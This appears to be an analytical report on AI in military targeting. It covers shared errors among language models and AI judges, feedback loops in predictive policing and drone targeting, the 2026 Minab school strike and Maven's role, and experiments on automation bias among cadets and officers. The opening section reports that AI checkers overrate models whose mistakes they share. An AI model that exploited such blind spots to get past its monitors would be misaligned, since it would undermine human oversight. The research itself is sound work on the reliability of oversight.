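The best measurements of shared error come from language models, and image models may share errors more or less often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more capable models, and Goel and colleagues also found the link with capability. When a model judged less accurate models, it overrated them because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

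Choosing a different type of checker may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two kinds of AI judge. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model is more likely to adopt an outside source's error if it already found that wrong answer plausible, so showing a checker the first model's verdict is riskiest where the two share a weakness. Searching for contradictions may not help, because shared errors that are consistent with one another don't produce any (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

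### Looking where the last targets were

A system can also develop a false picture of a whole region if it records only what it finds in the places it searches and then uses those records to choose where to search next. Researchers have studied this most closely in predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two largely poor and non-white areas had about 200 times as many arrests as the rest of the city, while estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly. Lum and Isaac ran the police records through an algorithm published by the company PredPol, and it flagged the same areas for more patrols. When they then assumed that police would record 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent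 them, the algorithm assigned a higher probability each day to most of the crime being in those places.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism with an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded crimes in areas A and B. Each day a ball is drawn at random and replaced, and its colour determines where the only officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. When the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run mix depends on the starting balls and on luck, so it doesn't reveal that the areas are alike. When the rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, the system eventually sends the officer only to B.

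Crimes reported by residents reduce the drift but do not end it. Correcting for how often the officer visits each area does. If 90 percent of visits go to A, the system discards 90 percent of the crimes the officer finds there and 10 percent of those found in B. In simulations, the records then settled around the true ratio of crime in A to crime in B.

The same mechanism applies to sensors directed by a model. If a drone spends nine days over one valley and one day over a neighbouring valley with just as many launchers, it will find about nine times as many in the first. A model that treats this as evidence that launchers are more common there will send the drone back. Bode and Bhila describe a similar drift in which a system keeps flagging people of a certain sex and appearance from one neighbourhood, and comes to treat everyone who fits that description as a threat. They offer no measurements,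 and both policing studies rely on simulation.

Other features of the models fit war badly. In the urn model, patrols never reduce crime, whereas a strike removes a launcher and the surviving crews may move elsewhere, so a system that keeps returning to the same valley should find fewer real targets over time. Satellites that photograph an entire region on a fixed schedule do not depend on the targeting system's earlier predictions. But targeting could be worse in one respect, because Ensign and colleagues assume that the officer records only real crimes, while a targeting system also records false detections. A valley with no launchers could build up a long history of false detections.

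### Automatic checks that bring in something new

Some automatic checks, like the heat sensor, draw on information from elsewhere. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes one built by Palantir, the Collateral Concern Check. It looks for civilians by searching for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places within a radius the user sets around a proposed target. It always searches the global No Strike List, and the user chooses any other data sets and how many times to run the check. A companion tool uses AI to scan material that staff rarely have time to read, such as aid workers' reports, news photographs and social media posts. Users confirm or reject what it finds.

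An aid worker's report of a clinic can reveal an error that analysts would miss by looking at the satellite image again. Searching for other sources might even have helped in Belgrade. Tenet's investigators later found a 1997 intelligence report with the embassy's correct address, which nobody had entered in the database because the report was mainly about something else.

A search that finds no signs of civilians is much weaker evidence than one that does. Suppose the software finds signs of civilians at 60 percent of the buildings where they are present and wrongly reports them at 5 percent of the others. If the chance that civilians were present was 50 percent before the search, a hit raises it to 92 percent, but an empty result lowers it only to 30 percent. Where the power is out and nobody is posting photographs, an empty result is even weaker evidence. Before the Belgrade strike, staff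 checked for sensitive sites nearby and found none because their databases had the embassy in the wrong place.

A person can also be part of the loop in which a system confirms its own nominations. Annett and Giordano argue that a system that ranks and filters what operators see narrows their judgment before they begin to exercise it. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) discusses an extreme example from a disputed report in the Israeli magazine +972. According to the magazine, a system called Lavender scored residents of Gaza as likely members of armed groups, and operators checked only that the person was male. If every true member is male, and so are 90 percent of the people the system wrongly nominates, that check has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so passing it barely raises the odds that the person is a member.

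People can also feed a machine's conclusion back to it. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated users who repeated a model's conclusions more often when the model was more confident. The repeated reports shifted the model's estimate even though they contained no new evidence.

### Breaking the loop

Each report traces back to one or more original observations, and under Huang and colleagues' rule, an estimate should change only when the set of distinct observations changes. A summary, a quotation or a renewed database entry adds nothing to that set, but a drone pass over the quarry or a telephone call to someone who has been inside the building does.

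To apply the rule, a headquarters has to record where each report came from. This is not always practical. *Event-Triggered Distributed Target Tracking via PRIMEX* (2026) notes that sensor networks with limited bandwidth often cannot trace the overlap between reports. Engineers then use cautious formulas that discard some real information to avoid overconfidence.

Even a good record is useless if the system ignores it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that AI verifiers gave too much credit to several papers from one clinical trial, even when they could recognise the connection. Huang and colleagues had more success when they trained two small models specifically to distinguish a labelled copy from a new observation. The models barely made this distinction after ordinary training, but the specific training reduced the drift after eight repetitions by about 90 percent.

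Expiry dates help if they run from the last observation and only a new observation can extend them. They will not correct a bias in where the sensors go. Ensign and colleagues made old records fade in their policing simulation, but the officer still ended up in one area because the new records came from there too. A force would also have to send some sensors to places where the model predicts nothing. After Belgrade, US agencies agreed to report whenever a foreign embassy moved, and planned to ask other governments for help in locating their buildings. This brought in information that a review of target files would not have produced.

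An outside check uses sources that played no part in choosing the target, such as troops who reach the site, local hospitals or aid organisations, to find out what a weapon hit. This takes time, and Annett and Giordano expect forces under pressure to be tempted to skip it. Engineers can at least keep unchecked strikes out of the training data, so that it doesn't include a burnt tanker as an example of a launcher.

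## Why did human approval not prevent the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air and missile campaign against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US target records listed the building as part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, which it had once been. Commanders seem to have approved the strike based on that record, and apparently nobody checked it against a recent picture of the building first.

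Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to American news organisations. Some of them may have spoken to more than one outlet, so reports that seem to confirm each other could share a source. Admiral Cooper, the head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). In July, the Associated Press (2026) found that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings.

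### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The images are firmer evidence than most of what follows because they don't depend on an unnamed official's memory.

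In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders, the Los Angeles Times reported, as summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020 Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

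Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, gives a different account in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He writes that the analyst "raised concerns" that nobody heeded, and that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". A supervisor who read the warning and dismissed it would be at fault for poor judgment, but better judgment would not have helped if no one working on the target could see the warning. The Los Angeles Times account is probably more reliable because it describes what investigators found, while Kaine relied on public reporting. It is not known whether the analyst also told anyone directly.

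Reviewers looked at the building several times, but none of them updated the database. Validation relies on the target folder to identify the building, so reviewers who only validated the target would have been no more likely to discover the school on the fifth review than on the first. In a hypothetical list where 2% of buildings change use each year, about 18% of entries will be wrong after ten years, and reviewers who read only the entries will miss all of these errors.

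The age of the imagery may not fully explain the failure. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, some three years after the fence appeared. If that is right, an analyst who studied the imagery could have seen the fence and the second entrance. These would not have proved that the building was a school, since military bases also have internal fences, but they would have been a reason to check. The school also had bright blue and pink paint and sports fields, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*.

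The last known chance to correct the record came shortly before the war. The Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts that prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, but senior commanders bypassed them, according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the opening of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab adds that analysts had been unable to update all the information in time. Headquarters therefore seems to have known that part of its list was out of date, but not which entries were wrong.

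An alert about an entry's age does not show what the building is now. If most of the Iranian entries had such an alert, the one for Minab would have looked like hundreds of others, but nobody has published a count. Even so, checking them all need not have taken long. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If all of them had alerts and an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare each with a recent image, the work would have taken 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 31 analysts. Gathering the images might have taken longer, but these were fixed buildings on lists drawn up before the war, so staff could have started months earlier.

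### The strike and the dead

The attack came on a Saturday morning, as children were starting their school week. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reports that families were racing back to collect them. A UN fact-finding mission later found that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk and says the mission concluded that it was aimed at the school.

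That finding is compatible with the stale-data explanation, because a missile can hit exactly where planners aimed it even if they are wrong about what is there. EconoTimes reports that the mission also saw reasonable grounds for treating the strike as the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object. Whether a mistaken belief about the building affects anyone's legal responsibility is a separate question.

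Published counts of the dead run from 156 to 182:

- The UN mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes. YAC News gives the mission's figure as at least 156.
- Two legal scholars, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, give at least 157 dead, among them 120 pupils and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded.
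- Michigan Public (2026), carrying a report from March, gives at least 165.
- Iran's ambassador to the United Nations gave at least 175, according to The Independent. American outlets have also used that figure.
- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, which makes 182.

A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. The same number therefore appears once as a count of children and once as the total, and one may be a misreading of the other. The mission's figure deserves the most weight because it comes from an investigation by a body that was not a party to the war.

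### Was the software to blame?

Many early commentators suspected AI, partly because the Pentagon was then in a public dispute with Anthropic. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign rejected that explanation. The New York Times reported in March that the military's inquiry would probably blame outdated targeting information, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, also argues that the Defense Department's practices were the problem, whether or not its targeting process included AI.

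This side has some historical support, because people made a similar error by hand before the Belgrade embassy bombing. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 the jobs were hard to fill. By his account, long before the Pentagon had software to propose targets, it had too few people who knew how to check them.

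Critics of the software argue, according to heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, that Maven took the wrong classification from the database, that nobody verified it, and that the speed of the process left less room for careful review. They blame the whole process rather than the language model used in it.

The strongest evidence for them comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which EconoTimes summarises. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the school site. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Building a list of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

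Pentagon officials reply that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that human commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that a person had made the final decision at Minab. This was his personal assessment, but nobody has published evidence against it, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. Even if he is right, that does not answer the critics, who are asking what that person had checked.

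Both sides agree that the error began with a wrong entry and that people failed to correct it. They disagree about whether the missile would have hit the school if planners had built the list by hand. The school had been on a target list for years, so Maven did not discover it, but the software may have moved it into the first day's strikes.

Whether Maven removed a check on targets depends on what staff used to do in the hours it saved. No check was lost if they spent that time copying coordinates between systems, but if someone normally opened a picture of each building in the process, the software removed an unplanned safeguard. Maven's records could help settle this by showing how highly it ranked the school and how long an operator kept the entry open.

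The alerts complicate the arguments on both sides. Critics have to account for the fact that a computer system marked the intelligence as old and people chose to go ahead. But a ranked recommendation may have made the alerts easier to dismiss, since an old entry looks more current on a list produced that morning. Anyone who took its appearance there as confirmation fell into circular reporting, in which repeated information is mistaken for independent evidence. It isn't clear whether the alerts appeared in Maven itself or in another program.

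On current evidence, the wrong record and the decision not to re-verify it are enough to explain the strike. Maven probably contributed, but nobody outside the investigation can say how much.

Central Command has since acted as though software could have caught the mistake. The Yeshiva World, relaying Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The platform can now reassess underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff have also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so another headquarters working directly from them could miss a warning in Maven, as happened with the 2019 note. A commander in a hurry can also bypass the improved alerts.

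### What each person would have needed to see

The Minab strike was approved, but apparently without any real verification of the target. Kaine's letter refers to the school's place on "lists of verified targets", but "verified" there is the status of a list entry, which the entry could keep without anyone looking at the building. The only person publicly known to have noticed the change before the strike is the analyst in 2019, whose finding was entered in the wrong tool.

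The table follows the target through the sign-offs that US doctrine provides for, along with one specialist review.

| Who could have stopped it | What they would have needed | What reports say happened |
|---|---|---|
| Database staff | The 2019 note | It never reached the database |
| Vetting agencies | A recent image, or the note | Unclear whether anyone asked them |
| Civilian-harm specialists | Public information about the school | They did not assess the site |
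| Legal adviser | A folder that identified a school | Unknown |
| Approving commander | The age of the intelligence on this target | Senior commanders bypassed the alerts |
| Whoever confirmed the target before launch | A current view of the site | Unknown |

Vetting is meant to catch this kind of error, but it is optional. Central Command reviewed targets before the campaign. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the command asked the intelligence agencies to vet them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign.

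Even a full vetting panel might have passed the school as a valid target. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the target database and also has one of the panel's four votes, so an analyst there who consulted the agency's own entry would have agreed with it. Intercepted messages might have misled the National Security Agency, because there was a real base next door. The geospatial agency had the best chance of catching the error, if its analysts looked at a new image instead of the one already in the target folder.

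Civilian-harm specialists would have started from different sources. Kaine writes that publicly available data clearly showed a school, and targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for a person to examine. This check would have taken few resources and would not have depended on the military's own records. Bloomberg reported that the specialists never assessed the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

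A lawyer given a folder that described a Revolutionary Guard facility had little reason to object. The collateral damage estimate would have had the same weakness, since staff could have correctly estimated the harm to people near the school and missed everyone inside. If the school had been on the no-strike list, comparing coordinates should have exposed the conflict. But a list compiled from the same records would probably have omitted the school.

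The commander could have prevented the strike with less information than anyone else needed. It would have been enough to learn that nobody had confirmed the building's use for years and to hold the strike until someone did. The commander may have seen the school only as one line in a long plan. Still, senior commanders are the only people in the sequence reported to have had both a warning and the authority to act on it. The reports do not name them or establish what they saw about this building.

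After that, only someone with a live view of the site could have caught the mistake. A cruise missile has no crew to notice a playground, so the view would have had to come from a drone, a satellite or a person nearby. It would probably have shown children, since the strike took place on a Saturday morning in term time.

### An investigation without a published report

According to CNN's sources, the military completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week, and they pointed to US responsibility. In March the Pentagon opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. Michigan Public reported that investigators would interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. According to lawmakers, the general submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command has held it since.

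By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, because the review needed to be independent of any agency that had played a part in the strike. That concern is reasonable, since the Defense Intelligence Agency would have been reviewing its own database. But Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

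The official said that the report needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The sources' explanation was that senior leaders did not want a repeat of the previous year, when a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Trump, who had earlier tried to blame Iran for the school strike, conceded in July that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible. He also doubted that there could be "a conclusive report".

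Members of Congress have tried several ways to get the findings. In June senators sought to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the investigation (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). On 13 July Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked for the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Kaine's letter of 24 July contained seven questions, to be answered by 14 August, including how an analyst can formally report a doubt about a target, what happens to the target afterwards, and when the Pentagon will release its report.

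That last question was still open in the autumn. In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. As of 23 October, according to EconoTimes, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. The elections took place on 3 November, and news coverage in the following weeks gave no sign that the report had come out.

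## How often do people catch a machine's mistake, and how does checking affect their trust?

According to people involved in the Minab review, some staff trusted Maven too much. The Pentagon has not published how often the software was right or how often staff followed it, so outsiders cannot test that claim. The available evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave simulated machine advice to cadets, soldiers and members of the public. Military participants seldom gave up a right answer because a machine disagreed with them, but their initial answers were quite often wrong. The experiments did not test what happens after a machine has been right hundreds of times in a row.

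*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) illustrates the danger of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's advice, with the US Patriot air-defence system. Established practice was to rely on the system's automated settings, and its faulty tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

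Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a machine's wrong advice. For example, an analyst might approve a school as a target because the software has listed it as a barracks. The bias can also lead to errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, such as when an analyst overlooks people in a courtyard because the software did not mark them.

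### What calibrated trust requires

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches accuracy. Accepting 90 percent of the recommendations from a machine that is right 90 percent of the time would be a poor rule for a reviewer, even though it seems to fit this definition.

Suppose such a machine sorts 100 vehicles into launchers and trucks and gets 90 right. A reviewer working alone would get 80 right, and the two make unrelated mistakes. On average, both are right on 72 vehicles and both are wrong on two. They disagree on the other 26, where the machine is right 18 times and the reviewer eight times. A reviewer who always keeps their own answer gets 80 right, and one who always accepts the machine's answer gets 90. A reviewer who accepts the machine's answer in nine out of ten disagreements, chosen at random, gets about 89.

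A reviewer who knows only the two averages does best by accepting everything, which from outside looks exactly like automation bias. Review improves on the machine's results only if the reviewer can tell which disagreements are the machine's mistakes. Someone who correctly overrides the machine six times and wrongly overrides it twice gets 94 right. To detect this skill, a headquarters has to know whether its staff or the software was right when they disagreed, not just how often they agreed.

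People's trust in a system can also differ from their reliance on it. An officer may distrust a system but follow it anyway because there is no time to do anything else. Some of the studies below recorded what people did with advice, and others asked how they felt about it.

### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They practised on five pictures, with feedback, and then identified ten more under a time limit. After each answer, they usually received a recommendation from an adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser was also described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still going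 through it. The advice was randomly right or wrong, regardless of how the adviser was described.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the trials with advice. Random advice that is right half the time will contradict a first answer in about half the trials. So if participants rarely changed an answer the adviser agreed with, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. They switched most often when the adviser was a fully tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to switch for an AI than for a human, perhaps because they expected even an unfinished AI to do better than a novice.

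Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They scored participants on their knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 percent at the lowest scores, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

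The curve shows who relied on the AI most, not who relied on it too much, because a switch counted as reliance whether the advice was right or wrong. Some reliance was also reasonable given what participants knew. They averaged 2.65 right answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser, and participants had no way of knowing that the advice was no better than chance.

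### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a required international relations course, and 236 completed it for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course points. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets saw five easier pictures and then five harder ones, with ten or seven seconds for each. After receiving the advice, they saw their first answer again and gave a final one. The figures for automation bias come from the easier pictures, which participants could check against a guide.

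When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it, compared with 18.2 percent for comparable members of the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals are fairly wide (4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public) but do not overlap.

Kahn and colleagues also give much lower figures for the same kind of error, 3.9 percent for cadets and 9.0 percent for the public. These figures are based on all trials (20 errors in 516 for cadets and 143 in 1,592 for the public), including those in which the AI was right and this error was impossible. Because the AI was wrong about half the time, the error rates when it was wrong were roughly 7.8 and 18.0 percent, close to the adjusted estimates. The adjusted estimates are therefore a better measure of how often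 people followed the AI when it was wrong.

The cadets did not catch all of the other 92 percent of the AI's errors. There were only two possible answers, so a cadet who started with the wrong one already agreed with a wrong AI and had no reason to switch. In practice rounds, which had no time limit, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If both groups did equally well in the timed trials, then for every 100 wrong recommendations, cadets started with the right answer in 77 cases, abandoned it in about eight and caught 69 errors. The public caught about 34. These estimates could be some way off, because accuracy may have changed under the time limit. But they suggest that people missed most of these errors because they had independently made the same mistake, and training them to resist the machine would not have helped in those cases.

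### Did people reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice, was far more common than automation bias among both the cadets and the public. They classify 229 of the cadets' trials and 718 of the public's as aversion, which is 44.4 and 45.1 percent of the same totals.

The totals seem too high to count only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which is how Kahn and colleagues describe them. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy trials, and about four-ninths of those included AI advice, which makes about 524 easy trials with advice of any kind. The advice would have contradicted the first answer in only half of those. The reported total for cadets is 516, which is close to the number of all easy trials with advice. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, close to the reported 1,592. The "rejections"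 therefore seem to include people who had the right answer, received AI advice that agreed with it and kept their answer.

Some participants must have turned down good advice, but the published counts don't show how many. Kahn and colleagues also point out that a person who declines to switch may be confident in their first answer and have nothing against the AI. A cadet who did well in practice and has compared the wing and tail with the guide has some reason to be confident, even when wrong.

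### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better judges of when to use it, though they say they can't prove this. The cadets did know more about AI and were more guarded about it. When asked whether AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by about seven percentage points, while among the public those who agreed led by about 27 points.

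The regression only weakly supports this explanation. Neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice once the regression controlled for whether respondents were at West Point. The way the academy selects students might explain the difference, or the cadets may have tried harder because the survey was part of a course.

Kahn and colleagues also say that the cadets showed calibrated trust because they paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was fully tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, while the comparable public hardly distinguished between the two. Overall switching rates are about twice as high in the summary tables as in the text, so the ratio is more informative than the levels. But the two kinds of adviser were equally accurate, so the cadets were responding to a description,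 which is sensible if the description is true. The experiment could not show whether they would have noticed a supposedly well-tested system performing badly, because it gave them no feedback on the adviser's performance.

Several differences between the groups weaken the comparison. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become widespread. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that most people still know little about AI, but they accept that the later date partly explains the cadets' higher scores for AI knowledge and experience. The public sample came from nine countries and was 43 percent male, while the cadets attended an American academy and were 72 percent male.

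All the participants were also young people playing a short game with no lives at stake. A colonel approving dozens of targets on a night shift might do better or worse. The design could measure only errors of commission. In trials without advice, participants were told that their team could not be reached and had no chance to revise their answer, so the results don't show how often people miss a danger because the machine gave no warning.

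### Soldiers who discounted the machine

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, came closer to real targeting. Researchers rebuilt the interface of a working decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

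*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises the results of this joint work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, which Shereshevsky says legal and ethical scholars often assume without testing.

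This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence that they judge machines badly, because approving fewer of a system's strikes is an error only if its information is as reliable as the officers'. Closing the gap is not necessarily an improvement, since an explanation could do so by making people readier to approve sound and unsound recommendations alike. The abstract says that explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations, which would be more valuable. University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey with simulated decisions, so participants knew that no strike would follow. Shereshevsky also cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

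In an Australian experiment, machine labels made no detectable difference. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 short video clips each and had them play a gunner protecting a patrol from 500 metres away. Each clip showed a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee could click to shoot. Some clips had no labels, and others had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, either correct or incorrect. The rules allowed fire only after positive identification of hostile intent.

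Neither the presence nor the accuracy of labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. The researchers had also warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

The object the stranger carried mattered much more. If the model is read as an ordinary logistic one, its estimates for the sharper version of one set of clips imply that trainees were right about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger had a camera. They usually shot the person with the camera. A correct label could have prevented many of those mistakes, so ignoring the machine hurt their accuracy in this case.

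The experiment had 81 participants, so it could have missed a real effect. In one set of clips, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of correct labels runs from a modest reduction in the odds of a right decision to more than a tripling. The result shows that trainees didn't obey the labels blindly, but it doesn't show that labels are useless.

People can be much more deferential when they are less sure of what they have seen. In another simulation, participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians when they could not be certain, and a robot then disagreed with them at random. In most cases of disagreement, they reversed their identifications and their decisions to kill, and did substantially worse as a result. Horowitz and Kahn likewise found that people switched their answers more often on harder pictures. Reviewers who can see an aircraft's wings or a man's rifle can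 check the machine's identification against the picture. A commander has much less to check when a target appears as one line in a plan, so the low rates of deference at West Point may not carry over to the people who approve strikes.

### What officers say they would trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers about their attitudes but did not test their behaviour. The participants were senior students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the armed forces will choose future generals and admirals. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that nearly 100 officers took part and gave more than 800 ratings in total.

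Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology used in a large war against an equal opponent. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision, degree of autonomy and regulation, and how many civilians died and soldiers survived when the Army used it. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate each feature's separate effect on trust. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

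| Feature | Version | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Moderate | 0.59 |
| | Maximum | 0.70 |
| Autonomy | Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| | Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection | 0.68 |
| Oversight | International regulation | 0.67 |
| Civilian deaths | Highest number | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. Going from the lowest number of deaths to the highest reduced trust by 0.31, nearly three times the effect of going from moderate to maximum precision. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human involvement did not always increase trust. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

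The averages in the table are all on the trusting side of neutral, except for the version with the most civilian deaths. Lushenko presents these officers as sceptical, but it would be fairer to describe their trust as conditional. Some of their comments were sceptical, including one officer's statement that "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

The survey can't show whether an officer would catch a bad recommendation, because participants were told how many civilians had died. An approving officer learns that only afterwards, if at all. Before a strike, the officer has to rely on signs such as test results and the presence of other people in the process.

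In a November 2023 follow-up that complicates the West Point findings, nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities, answered similar questions. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. Young people with military training evidently don't always express caution about AI.

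### Judging before or after the machine

A reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first may notice only the evidence that supports it. Answering first prevents this, but the reviewer may then defend that answer out of pride or habit. None of the military experiments compared the two orders. Kahn and colleagues had everyone answer before the advice arrived, while Dobos and colleagues showed the labels with the video. Wrong advice did little damage in either experiment, but the tasks were so different that we can learn almost nothing about the effect of order by comparing them.

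Research outside the military has the same gap. The radiology residents all read the mammograms on their own first, so we don't know how they would have classified them with the AI's opinion already on the screen. The face-matching experiment suggests that answering first protects people against bad advice but also makes good advice harder to accept.

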